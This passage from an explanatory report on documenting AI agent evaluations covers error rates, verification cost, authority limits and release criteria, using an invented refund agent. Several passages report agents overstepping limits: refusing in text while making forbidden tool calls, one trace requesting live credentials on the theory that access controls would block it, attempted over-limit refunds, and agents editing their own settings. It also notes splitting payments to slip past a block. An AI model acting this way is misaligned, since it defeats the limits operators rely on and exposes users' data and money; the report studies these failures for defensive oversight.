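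Testing many measures also produces chance findings. Im made eight comparisons to test whether automatic safeguards changed the agents' behaviour. One had a *p*-value of 0.030, which would normally count as significant, but a standard correction for multiple comparisons raised it to 0.240. Someone who reported only that comparison could have claimed an effect that may not exist.

A developer can guard against selective reporting by naming the main measure before the test and publishing the others whatever they show. This is better than reporting fewer measures, because a developer could still report only the most favourable one. Im had specified the eight comparisons in advance. Sediqin and colleagues published both of their conflicting results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, not only the more favourable one. A single overall score also leaves room for choice, because someone has to decide which measures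 to include and how to weight them.

Publishing the number of successes for each request also lets readers check all three success rates by recalculating them, without seeing any customer's messages.

### The error fields on a card

An evaluation card should include the following fields. The shop has not measured everything in them, and it should mark what is unmeasured instead of leaving a blank.

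| Field | What to record | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of failure | What counts as an error, and which runs the rate covers | Grader's failures and crashes; all 1,000 runs |
| Main measure | Which rate the tester chose as the headline, and when | Average success; date of the choice not recorded |
| Average success | Successes and total, with a range that treats the task as the unit | 900 of 1,000; 90%, plus or minus 2.4 to 3.4 points |
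| Repeated runs | Runs per task, successes for each task, and success in all runs | Five runs; 150 of 200 requests passed all five |
| Clusters | Which kinds of task account for the failures | 50 requests account for all 100; common features not analysed |
| Severity | Number of errors at each level, and the worst one | Not assessed |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence identifies its failures | Not measured |
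| Robustness | Success with rephrased requests, failing tools and changed data | Not measured |
| Grader error | Who rechecked how many passes and failures, how they chose them, and what they found | Employees rechecked 100 random passes, 6 wrong; no failures rechecked |
| Corrected success | The rate after the audit, with its range | 84.6%; roughly 79% to 88% from the audit's sampling error |

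## Verification cost: what it takes to know the work is right

Verification cost is the time or money needed to find out whether an agent's output is right. The invented shop learned that its agent's 90% score was nearer 84.6% only because employees reread 100 runs. In daily use, the shop has to check every request it wants to be sure of, and this can determine whether the agent saves any work.

Verification cost is separate from the cost of running the agent, which is mostly model fees, and from the cost of running a benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, spent roughly $40,000 running the original Holistic Agent Leaderboard. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, separates the system's running cost from the time an expert spends prompting, monitoring, reviewing and correcting it. An evaluation card should also report reviewing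 and correcting separately, because every output needs review but only the wrong ones need correction.

Few published evaluations report even the running cost. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues used a language model to screen 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks. Of the 518 that met their definition, 20.7% reported a cost, meaning the money or tokens spent running the agent. The model's cost labels matched the researchers' own on a hand-labelled sample, so the figure is probably about right. The researchers did not look for the cost of checking the agent's work, which is probably reported even less often.

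### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose a clerk needs 10 minutes to handle a refund request by hand. With the agent, the clerk checks every result and redoes the wrong ones from the beginning:

average time per request = checking time + error rate × redo time

With a 2-minute check and the audited error rate of 15.4%, the average time is 2 + 0.154 × 10, or about 3.5 minutes. If the check takes 8 minutes because the clerk has to read the whole case, the average rises to about 9.5 minutes and the agent saves almost no time. The agent breaks even when the check takes about 8.5 minutes, which is its success rate multiplied by the 10 minutes of manual work.

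In this example, the length of the check matters more than the error rate. Lowering the agent's error rate to 1% would save the clerk another 1.4 minutes per request, while shortening the check from 8 minutes to 2 saves 6. The uncertainty in the shop's audit matters little, because across its whole range the average time with a 2-minute check stays between about 3.3 and 4.1 minutes.

The formula assumes that the clerk catches every error and can fix it in the time it takes to redo the request. It therefore works best if the clerk checks before the money is sent, in which case the check also serves as an approval. The formula leaves out the agent's running cost and assumes that the clerk makes no mistakes when working by hand.

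### When the checker misses errors

If the 2-minute check misses a third of the errors, about 5 in 100 requests go out wrong, or about 4 if the clerk always notices a crashed run. But the average time falls to 3.0 minutes, because nobody redoes the requests whose errors went unnoticed. Measured by time alone, the less careful check would look better.

| How the shop handles requests | Average staff time | Wrong results per 100 requests |
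|---|---|---|
| By hand | 10 minutes | 0 (assumed) |
| Agent, 8-minute check that catches everything | 9.5 minutes | 0 |
| Agent, 2-minute check that catches everything | 3.5 minutes | 0 |
| Agent, 2-minute check that misses a third of errors | 3.0 minutes | 5 |

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) recommends reporting time saved together with the extra errors that reach the user. Dividing the time saved by the number of extra errors gives the "break-even defect cost", the time lost per error at which the tool stops being worthwhile. The imperfect 2-minute check saves 7 minutes per request and lets through 0.051 extra errors, so the break-even cost is about 136 minutes. If sorting out a wrong refund takes the shop longer than that, it would be better off handling requests by hand.

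Lijo's calculation also applies to an older experiment with management consultants, which used a task the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. By this calculation, the AI was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct.

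Lijo also tested how much checking it takes to find errors, using one AI model to check another's financial briefs. Each brief had nine figures, and Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of the briefs. The checker caught none of the planted errors when it couldn't look up any lines in the companies' accounts, 32% when it could look up one line, 48% with three, and 100% with nine.

In another part of the experiment, 30% of the briefs contained an error. A checker that knew this let no errors through. A checker that had been told the rate was 3% made about seven fewer look-ups per brief and let an error through in 22.5% of the briefs. Each time it missed an error, it had not looked at a line that would have exposed it. The experiment used a single model whose instructions stated the price of each look-up, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to people. But the result suggests that an inflated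 success rate is a practical danger, because a clerk who believes the agent is right 90% of the time may check less carefully than one who knows about the audit.

### Review time in professional work

In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) applied a similar formula to real measurements. They used 220 tasks, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck, from 44 occupations. An expert needed an average of 404 minutes per task, worth $361 at typical wages. Reviewing a model's version took 109 minutes, worth $86.

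GPT-5 finished the task in roughly 4.5 minutes, about 90 times faster than the expert. Graders preferred its work to the expert's in 39% of comparisons. If an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each GPT-5 version and 404 minutes redoing the task in the other 61% of cases, the average total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is only 1.12 times faster than the expert working alone. GPT-5's fees hardly matter here because they came to less than a dollar per task.

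The expert could instead ask the model to try again until the result is good enough. This raises GPT-5's speed advantage to 1.39 times, but it makes working with a weak model slower. The older GPT-4o won only 12.5% of comparisons, so the expert would review eight versions on average and take more than twice as long as without AI.

The figure of 1.12 is probably too low, because work can be usable without being better than an expert's. When other experts rated the GPT-5 outputs that had lost, only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert redid only that share of the 61% of outputs that did not win, GPT-5's advantage would be about 2.2. Lijo calculates that the advantage could range from 1.12, if every output that does not win has to be completely redone, to 3.56, if none needs any work.

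GPT-5 dates from 2025, and current models would need fewer redos, but their work would still take time to review. If an expert spends 109 minutes on every output, even an instant and perfect model would make the work only 3.7 times faster. The 109 minutes comes from graders who were seeing each task for the first time, so a practised reviewer might be quicker. The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice all bad work, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

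### Trials with software developers

Productivity trials avoid some of these assumptions by timing people at work. The best-known is by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. According to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in early 2025, in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

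Lijo reanalysed the trial's public data and found that even this result depends on the choice of average. The typical task took 19% longer, but total hours rose by 24%. The data are also consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks. After a colleague's review, developers spent 14.9 minutes correcting each AI-assisted task and 9.7 minutes correcting each of the others. This could mean that they missed more errors in their own checks when using AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

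The slowdown probably no longer holds. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI. For the nine developers who were also in the first trial, Lijo reports time savings of 18% or 25%, again depending on which average is used. Birchtree's blog post *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's conclusion that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but that the data are only very weak evidence of how much.

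The trials are also of limited use for documentation because their total times combine writing prompts, waiting, checking and repair. A 20% saving could come from a fast agent whose work is slow to check, or from developers who barely check at all. Developers' impressions are a poor substitute for measurement, since those in the first trial misjudged the effect of AI on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

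### How businesses check agents in daily use

Most businesses with working agents seem to rely on people to check them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 development teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results are based on the 86 survey responses about agents in live or pilot use. When asked how they evaluated their agents, 74% said people checked the outputs, 52% said they used a model as judge, and 42% said they used fixed rules.

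Only 31 respondents answered this question, so the 74% represents about 23 systems. Because respondents could choose several methods, the survey question doesn't fully support the paper's summary that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", though the interviews do support it. Every interviewed team that used a model as judge also had people review its verdicts.

Some of these teams reduced the amount of expert review. The judge gave each output a confidence score, and experts reviewed the low-scoring outputs and a random sample of the rest. This works only if low confidence reliably indicates errors, which the earlier evidence on agents' own confidence gives reason to doubt. The random sample is essential because it lets the teams estimate how many errors the judge missed.

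Checking is easiest when a program can do it. Pan and colleagues describe coding agents as a rare case where this is possible, since developers can compile the code and run tests on it. An agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approvals is at the other extreme, because its developers may learn of a mistake only when it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic theory around such delays. They define the cost of verifying a task as

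cost to verify = wage × feedback delay / experience

The feedback delay is the time until the true result is known. Experience shortens it because experts can often foresee the result, but experts charge more, so their checks are not necessarily cheaper. The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that agents can do more cheaply than people, minus the share that people can afford to verify. Catalini and colleagues predict that this gap will widen because computing keeps getting cheaper while human attention does not. They also predict that businesses will increasingly use agents whose work nobody has checked.

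With the refund agent, for example, the delay matters because a customer who receives too little will complain within days, but one who receives too much may never mention it. If the shop relied on complaints, it would find underpayments easily but hardly ever find overpayments.

However, the formula is weak as a measure because it multiplies the wage by the whole delay, as if the shop paid someone to wait. Catalini and colleagues justify this by treating the delay as a period in which the checker is liable for an undiscovered error. That is a reasonable way to think about risk, but a shop can't use it to estimate how many minutes of work to plan for. The paper also reports no measurements of the gap.

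The prediction that the gap will widen assumes that people keep doing the checking. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026), also a theoretical paper, assumes that verification effort grows in proportion to output, except where tests or proofs can check the work. The gap should therefore widen most in work like the insurance approvals and least in programming.

### Cost per solved task

Testers who do report costs often divide the total by the number of successes. Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026), in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, did this for agents that repair, adjust and build computer models of electrical equipment. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, then

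cost per solved task = cost of a successful run + (1 − *p*)/*p* × cost of a failed run

Across 2,041 runs, the success rate affected the time and energy used per solved task far more than the amount used in a single run did. On tasks that required building a model from a specification, one agent succeeded in 1 of 48 runs and needed about 70 hours of running time per solved task. After the researchers doubled the limit on its output, it succeeded in 32 of 62 runs and needed 5.2 hours per solved task. The AI model that used the least energy per run used 8.6 kilojoules in a typical run on repair tasks, but 215 kilojoules per solved task, because it passed 8 of 111.

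The formula only works if someone recognises the failures. In this study, an independent program tested every result, and the energy figures exclude the time that testing took. If an engineer had spent 10 minutes checking each result instead, the agent with one success in 48 would have required eight hours of checking per solved task.

Before work can be checked automatically, someone has to write and test a program for each new kind of task. Li and colleagues call this labour the largest cost of all, one "which no meter records". It is done only once for each kind of task, so it matters less as the number of tasks grows. If a programmer at the refund shop spent 40 hours on a program that cut the clerk's check from 8 minutes to 2, the shop would recover the time after 400 requests.

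### Whose cost is it?

One could object that verification cost doesn't belong in a description of an agent, because it depends on the checker and the task. An experienced clerk checks faster than a new one, and deciding whether a customer is entitled to a refund takes the same reading whichever agent proposed the refund. Two shops with identical agents could report checking times of 2 minutes and 8 minutes, and a buyer might wrongly conclude that one agent was better.

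The agent affects the figure, although the objection is right that the figure does not describe the agent alone. A refund agent that attaches the order and the relevant policy clause saves the clerk from searching for them, while one that writes long justifications gives the clerk more to read. In the study by Li and colleagues, three of the agent's failed attempts at power-system tasks came with reports that contained evidence of the failure, so an engineer could have rejected them by reading the reports, without repeating the simulations.

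Error rates also depend on the tasks and the grader, but testers still publish them, along with the test conditions. Li and colleagues do the same with their costs, which they compare to the values on a component's datasheet that can't be interpreted without the test conditions. For verification cost, the conditions are who checked the work, what they compared it with, how long they took, and how many known errors they caught. The number of known errors caught matters most, because checkers can finish sooner by overlooking errors.

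The shop could measure this with errors from its own test. It has up to 66, from the 60 runs the grader failed and the 6 false passes employees found. It could mix 30 of these into a clerk's normal work without saying which they were. If the clerk caught 20, the shop would estimate that a third of errors get through. With only 30 errors, the true share could be from about 19% to 51%, so between 3 and 8 in 100 requests might go out wrong.

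Using the agent's real mistakes is better than planting errors, which Lijo warns can make checkers look more effective than they are. The 60 failures might still be easier to spot than average, because the automatic grader had already caught them. The card should therefore give the results for the 6 false passes separately, even though the number is tiny.

A team has to time its checks as they happen, because it cannot work out later from the agent's traces how long they took. Alzahrani (2026) tried to assess a research assistant agent from 306 days of records in *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research*. The 234,302 entries showed when the system was active, but not whether the researcher was reading, the model was working or a task was waiting in a queue. They also didn't show which results the researcher had finally accepted. Alzahrani concludes that estimating the time or cost per accepted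 piece of work would require naming each piece in advance, recording the human time spent on it, and having an independent person decide whether to accept it.

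## Authority limits: what the agent may do and whether the limits hold

An authority limit restricts what an agent may do without a person's approval. A clerk who checks a refund before it is paid is also approving it. If a shop can't have a clerk check every refund, it has to decide which ones the agent may pay alone. The invented refund agent has a limit of 100 dollars, and readers of its evaluation card need to know whether that limit held during the test.

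### Ability, permission, autonomy and prevention

Descriptions of agents often fail to distinguish what an agent can do, what it is permitted to do, how much of the work it does without a person (its autonomy), and what other systems prevent it from doing. The refund agent can request a 500-dollar refund because its payment tool accepts any amount. The shop's policy permits it to pay no more than 100 dollars on its own. It handles small refunds entirely without an employee. The shop's payment system rejects any refund over 100 dollars that has no approval on file.

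Each of these can change while the others stay the same. If the shop moved to a payment system without the block, the agent's permission would still end at 100 dollars, but only its instructions would keep it from spending more. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) show how much ability and autonomy can differ. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy but can do very little. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for advice can do a lot but has low autonomy.

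An agent's permissions cover more than payments. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies written with the consultancy Capgemini, counts the power to make binding commitments as part of an agent's authority. If the refund agent promises a customer 300 dollars in an email, the payment system will block the transfer but not the promise. The shop may have to honour the promise or disappoint the customer.

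### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement. Their scale has five levels, each named after the user's role. They illustrate the levels with an agent that researches the economic impact of generative AI.

| Level | User's role | What the user does in the research example | A refund agent at this level |
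|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and asks for help with single steps | Looks up an order when a clerk asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the agent's plan, does some of the tasks and can take over the rest | Drafts the reply while the clerk checks the payment |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, but cannot take over | Works through the case and asks the clerk which remedy to offer |
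| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords, resolves blockages and signs off important actions | Decides the case and asks for approval before it pays |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the log and can only switch the agent off | Pays every refund itself |

The model, tools and request are the same at all five levels of autonomy. Feng and colleagues use this to argue that autonomy is a design decision and doesn't simply follow from a more capable model.

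A single level cannot describe a product with several modes. A coding agent might ask before every command in one mode and run them without asking in another. Even the refund agent, which has only one mode, works at roughly level 5 for small refunds and level 4 for large ones. Readers told only "level 4" would think an employee approves every payment, while those told only "level 5" would not know that large refunds need approval. A card should give a level for each mode and each type of action, and state which mode the tester used.

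The scale also assumes that the user and the supervisor are the same person. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. For the refund agent, that is the customer, but an employee approves large refunds, so the card has to specify whose role the level describes.

A level number or role name can also mislead when given without its scale, because other scales use the same terms differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and tests, compares Feng and colleagues' levels with an older scale that names the AI's role instead of the user's. At level 3, the AI is a "collaborator" on the older scale, while the user is a "consultant" on the newer one. The choice of scale matters when companies set their controls by level. For example, the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and calls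 for stricter governance at the higher ones.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The certificate would cover only a specific combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, and would need renewal if any of these changed. To determine the level, an evaluator would first let the agent attempt the tasks alone, then gradually increase the user's help until the agent reached a set success rate.

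This procedure measures an agent's ability by how much help it needs. A refund agent that could settle every case alone would be rated level 5, even if the shop had designed it to ask for approval and it always did. Feng and colleagues also want developers to prove that an agent behaves at its certified level "and no higher". That requires a different test, in which the evaluator gives the agent a task it could finish alone and checks whether it stops to ask.

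### Documents for permissions

Several groups have proposed documents that state what an agent may do. The most formal is the Policy Card, a machine-readable file of rules for one deployed agent. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) gives each rule five parts: who acts, the action, its object, the condition and the effect. The effect allows the action, denies it or requires escalation to a person. The shop's rule would require the refund agent to escalate before issuing a customer refund of more than 100 dollars. The card also lists obligations, which are actions the agent must take whenever certain conditions hold, such as notifying someone. Any exception needs a named approver, a reason and an expiry date.

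Mavračić contrasts Policy Cards with model cards and system cards, which describe a system but set no binding rules for it. *The Agentic Automation Canvas* (Lobentanzer, 2026) treats Policy Cards as the deployment stage of a longer process that starts with a planning document. In that document, users and developers agree on an agent's purpose and expected benefits, and subtract the time people will spend overseeing it from the time it should save.

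A program can check that a Policy Card is complete and consistent, for example that it requires the company to keep logs for at least as long as the interval between reviews. But the card doesn't show whether the payment system applies the 100-dollar rule. Unless other software enforces the rule, it is only an instruction to the agent.

For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten practitioners who supervise agents in companies and surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance. The practitioners wanted an "agent card" that names the agent's owner, lists the tools and other agents it connects to, and gives its level of autonomy. They also wanted evidence of least privilege, meaning that the agent has access only to what its task requires.

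Their reason was that an agent often runs with all the access of the person who created it. One interviewee in healthcare described how a colleague without access to patient records could obtain them by using an agent made by someone who had it. Similarly, if the shop's manager set up the refund agent under a personal account, the agent might be able to open the payroll, and a card that listed only the refund limit would not show this.

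In the survey, 80.2% of respondents rated software that blocks agents when they break a policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails. Elsayed and Jones recommend generating the cards with AI governance software, which their employer, Credo AI, sells. The survey measured what executives say they want and did not test whether the cards prevent harm.

The World Economic Forum's playbook comes closer to a working procedure. Its Agent Capability and Authorization Profile records one agent's authority in one workflow, so an agent that works in two departments needs two profiles. The profile has seven sections: identity and scope, operating context, authority, controls, evaluation evidence, monitoring, and sign-offs. The authority section sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. For each action with serious consequences, it also states whether the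 action is reversible, who must approve it and where the agent should turn if approval fails.

Two of the playbook's requirements would improve most agent documentation. Every limit needs a technical enforcement point, so a company cannot complete the record with a rule that no system enforces. No critical limit may rely solely on supervision by another AI system. The playbook also states that an agent cannot pass on authority it does not have. If the refund agent called a second agent to make the payment, the second agent could do only what both agents' permissions allowed. This rule applies only between agents, so it would not prevent the case the healthcare interviewee described, in which a person uses a colleague's agent to see patient records.

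"Agent card" also names a file that agents read to find each other under the A2A protocol, a common standard for communication between agents. The A2A Project's *Agent discovery* lists the card's contents as the agent's web address, supported features, login method and skills, and the Agentic AI Foundation describes it in much the same way. The owner writes the list of skills, and the card doesn't record any tests, so a shop that says its agent "has an agent card" may mean only that other agents can contact it.

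Li and Tao (2026), in *AGENT-O*, use the term in yet another sense, for a structured report on a healthcare agent. They had GPT-5.1 assess 279 papers on such agents and found that reporting on governance and safety, which includes human review and override, was incomplete in 82.8% of them, compared with 25.8% for reporting on evaluation. The papers came from two earlier surveys and may not represent the whole field.

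### What an agent says and what it does

An agent may not observe a limit stated in its documentation, and its replies are poor evidence that it complies. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools in fields such as finance, law and medicine, with requests designed to make them retrieve protected data. They scored replies and actions separately. A reply counted as safe if it contained a refusal and none of the personal data planted in the tools. The actions counted as safe if the model attempted no forbidden tool calls.

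Masters and colleagues later reanalysed the published runs. Of the 4,855 replies judged safe from their text alone, 1,002 (20.6%) came with forbidden tool calls. In 997 of these, the model refused the request in its text.

Cartagena and Teixeira designed the original benchmark to measure this combination and reported it for each model. Masters and colleagues present it as a question the benchmark did not cover, but only their pooled percentage is new. That percentage also hides large differences between models. When the instructions encouraged the models to use their tools, 79% of GPT-5.2's refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Judging by the rates for each model, GPT-5.2 accounts for about two fifths of the 1,002 cases.

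The 20.6% is not an estimate for ordinary use, since most of the requests were attempts at manipulation and all six models are from early 2026 or before. Cartagena and Teixeira also scored the reply that came after the last tool call, so in some runs the model may have fetched the data first and then declined to pass it on. That is less alarming than refusing and acting at the same moment. With payments, however, it would make no difference, because the agent's reply cannot reverse a refund that has already been sent.

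The same experiment tested two ways of holding an agent to its limits. One was to instruct the agent to verify that each action was authorized. With this instruction, the share of GPT-5.2 runs without a forbidden attempt rose from 31% to 73%, but the model still attempted something forbidden in more than a quarter of runs. All the other models improved too.

The other was software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the tools' results. With the ordinary instructions, the share of runs in which a forbidden call led to planted data appearing in the reply fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often with the software as without it, which Cartagena and Teixeira describe as no detectable deterrent effect. But their design could hardly have detected one, because a model got no information about the block until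 one of its calls was blocked, and by then the run already counted as an attempt.

An agent's attempts to break rules matter even when software blocks them. In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly identified a request as manipulation in its reasoning and listed the rules against complying. It then reasoned that it could leave the decision to the access controls, and requested four passwords and keys for live systems. The controls blocked the requests. Without those controls, the same behaviour would have exposed the credentials, so a buyer with different software needs to know how often the agent tried.

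An agent may also attempt few forbidden calls because it rarely uses tools. For example, a refund agent that sent every case to an employee would never exceed its limit, but it would be useless. With ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. But it used no tools in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls between 11% and 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage came mainly from avoiding tools.

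Agents also overstep outside simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by its model Claude on real websites, which the company says had minimal real-world impact.

### Did the 100-dollar limit hold?

Of the invented shop's 200 test requests, 40 were for more than 100 dollars. The agent handled each of those 40 five times, for a total of 200 runs. No unapproved refund over the limit went through, and the payment system blocked 3 attempts to make one.

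The agent attempted an unapproved refund in 3 of the 200 runs (1.5%), and the payment system blocked each attempt. Reporting "no violations in 200 runs" would be true but misleading, because it would suggest that the agent had kept to the limit by itself. Without the block, the same behaviour would send out about 15 unapproved refunds in every 1,000 large requests.

The result is even weaker evidence about the payment system, which had to stop an unapproved refund only three times. The shop can test the block more thoroughly by submitting refunds directly to the payment system, without the agent. It could try a refund of 100.01 dollars, a refund with another customer's approval attached, and a 150-dollar refund split into two payments of 75. The split refund is the most likely to succeed, because a rule that checks each payment separately would allow both. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge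 the same weakness in their own checks and cite research in which combinations of individually harmless tool calls achieved a harmful result in over 90% of attacks.

The test also challenged the agent's own restraint at most 200 times. A run that crashed before the payment stage provides no evidence about the limit, and neither does one in which the agent correctly found that no refund was due. The three attempts may all have come from one badly worded request, or from three different ones. If all 40 customers were polite, the test provides little evidence about how the agent handles customers who insist or lie. Even 200 genuine tests without a violation would not rule out a small violation rate.

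The shop also has to define an attempted violation. Here, it means an instruction to pay without an approval on file. In some systems, though, the normal way to ask for approval is to submit the refund and let the payment system hold it until an employee responds. Counting those submissions as attempted violations would be wrong, because the agent would be following the rules.

The card should report figures for approvals separately. If a script approved every large refund during the test, the results show whether the agent asked for approval but not whether asking did any good. If an employee decided, the card should give how many refunds the employee refused and how many of those refusals were right. Feng and colleagues warn that approvers who lose interest start to rubber-stamp, and the World Economic Forum adds that agents may act faster than people can review. The Forum's remedies include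 rotating the approvers and regularly giving them cases with a known answer.

It should also count unnecessary requests for approval. Each one takes an employee's time, and a long queue of harmless refunds encourages employees to approve requests without checking them, which the limit was supposed to prevent.

| Field | What to record | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | The action, the threshold, and whether it covers promises and split payments | Refunds over 100 dollars need approval; promises and split payments not addressed |
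| Enforcement | The software or person that enforces the limit, and what else the agent can reach | Payment system; other access not checked |
| Tests | Runs in which the agent could have crossed the limit, and separate tests of the block | At most 200 runs, on 40 requests; block not tested separately |
| Attempts | Violations that succeeded and violations that the software blocked | 0 succeeded, 3 blocked |
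| Approvals | Who decided, and how many requests they granted, refused or found unnecessary | Not recorded |
| Changes | Who may raise or suspend the limit, and what testing must follow | Not recorded |

The last field matters because limits tend to loosen once an agent has worked well for a while. The World Economic Forum's playbook calls for new test results and new signatures whenever an agent's authority increases, including the signature of a named person who accepts the risk. If the shop raised its limit to 200 dollars, some of the 40 large requests would no longer need approval, so the old results would include fewer tests of the new limit. The shop would have to sort the runs by amount again and probably add requests above 200 dollars. The agent should have no access to the setting because, as Gertler and colleagues point out, some agents edit their own tools and settings during a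 run.

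## Release criteria: what result was required before use

A release criterion is a condition, set before testing, that an agent must meet before anyone uses it. Suppose the invented shop wrote down two criteria before its refund agent's first run. The agent's success rate had to be at least 80% after an audit of the grader. The test also had to show, with 95% confidence, that the agent would issue unapproved refunds over 100 dollars in fewer than 1% of large requests.

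The audited success rate of 84.6% is a measurement, and the 80% that the shop required is a threshold. The decision is whether to release the agent, release it with conditions or hold it back. Releasing an agent that had missed a threshold would be an exception. An announcement that "the agent passed our safety tests" gives only the decision, so readers can't tell what the tests measured, what result the company required, or whether it made an exception.

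Whether an agent passes can depend on the exact wording of the threshold. The shop's estimate of 84.6% is above 80%, but the audit's uncertainty range is roughly 79% to 88%. If the criterion had required the whole range to be above 80%, the agent would have narrowly failed. The shop could reasonably accept an estimate for ordinary mistakes, which a clerk can correct, and require 95% confidence for large payments that may be hard to recover.

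### Why the threshold needs a date

If the shop had seen the audited rate of 84.6% before setting a threshold, it could have chosen 80% and announced a pass, or 85% and justified a delay. It could also have changed the rate by choosing which runs to count, since dropping the 40 crashed runs would raise it to 88.1% (846 of 960). A dated criterion should therefore fix the measure, the grader, the runs that count and the threshold.

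Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) disclose a late rule change in *AgentStripes*. Their scale rates one released version of an agent from 0 to 7 stripes. Three language-model judges read the code and documentation and score 40 capabilities from 0 to 3, such as whether every run has a limit and whether actions with real-world effects wait for a person's approval. Fixed rules convert the scores into stripes, and a low score on a basic or safety capability caps the number of stripes.

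The researchers applied the scale to 30 public agent repositories. Under their earlier rules, no agent had zero stripes, 26 had one and four had two. After seeing these results, they added a rule that if the judges could not assess a basic or safety capability, the headline gives the lowest level the agent might have. With the same scores, nine agents then had zero stripes, 20 had one and one had two.

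The new rule is arguably better, because missing evidence can no longer raise an agent's level. But the nine agents fell to zero without anyone learning anything new about them. A company could also get the verdict it wanted by changing the rule.

### How many clean tests a threshold needs

A test without failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each test, the chance that it gets through *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

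(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*

To show a rate under 1%, the tester needs 0.99ⁿ to be below 0.05, which takes 299 tests.

| Independent tests, all without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

The refund agent handled each of 40 large requests five times, and no unapproved refund over the limit went out. If these 200 runs were independent tests, the upper bound on the rate of such refunds would be 1.5%, which is already too high to meet the criterion. If the agent always treats a given request the same way, the repeat runs add nothing and the bound is about 7%. The right figure is probably between the two.

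The shop could meet the criterion with 299 different large requests, so it needs 259 more, all without an unapproved payment. One failure would raise the required total to 473, and two to 628.

If the criterion had counted blocked attempts as well as completed payments, the three attempts that the payment system blocked would have put the agent's observed rate above the threshold. A criterion should therefore specify whether it applies to the agent alone or to the agent with its safeguards.

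A strict criterion also rejects many good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would pass all 299 tests only 22% of the time. At 0.1%, it would pass them all 74% of the time. This tempts developers to repeat the evaluation when an agent fails it. An agent that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 5% chance of meeting the criterion on a single attempt, but a 23% chance of meeting it at least once in five separate attempts. The record should list every attempt, including those the developer abandoned.

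### Documentation, code and runs as evidence

Naik and colleagues record the type of evidence for each capability separately from its score. For example, a shop can claim that its payment system blocks large refunds because the manual describes the block, because the code contains it, or because the block worked in a test. Documentation receives 50% of the credit for a score, code 70%, the developer's own runs 85%, a published test that anyone can repeat 95%, and testing by an assessor or an independent body 100%. An average of these credits, weighted towards capabilities that could cause more harm, determines how many stripes the agent can earn.

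Under a separate rule, documentation and code alone can earn an agent at most two stripes. To get more, it must demonstrate every applicable safety behaviour in actual runs. The researchers ran none of the 30 agents, so none could get more than two. Of the 18 agents whose level they could determine, 17 had one stripe and one had two. For the other 12 they could give only a range, mostly because the judges had not seen the necessary files.

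The levels also depended on what the judges read. When a new panel assessed the same evidence, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same. With a new panel and, for most agents, a different selection of files, only 11 of 22 did. All the judges came from one family of models, and no people rated the agents for comparison.

Even the higher levels would not establish a very low failure rate. For resistance to instructions planted in a document or web page, the scale requires at least 20 test cases, repeated five times each, with no successful attack. After 20 cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. Naik and colleagues advise against using a level to accept an agent for deployment, and they have not yet tested whether higher levels correspond to fewer failures. The scale is more useful for finding safeguards that nobody has tested in a run.

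### Deriving a threshold from costs

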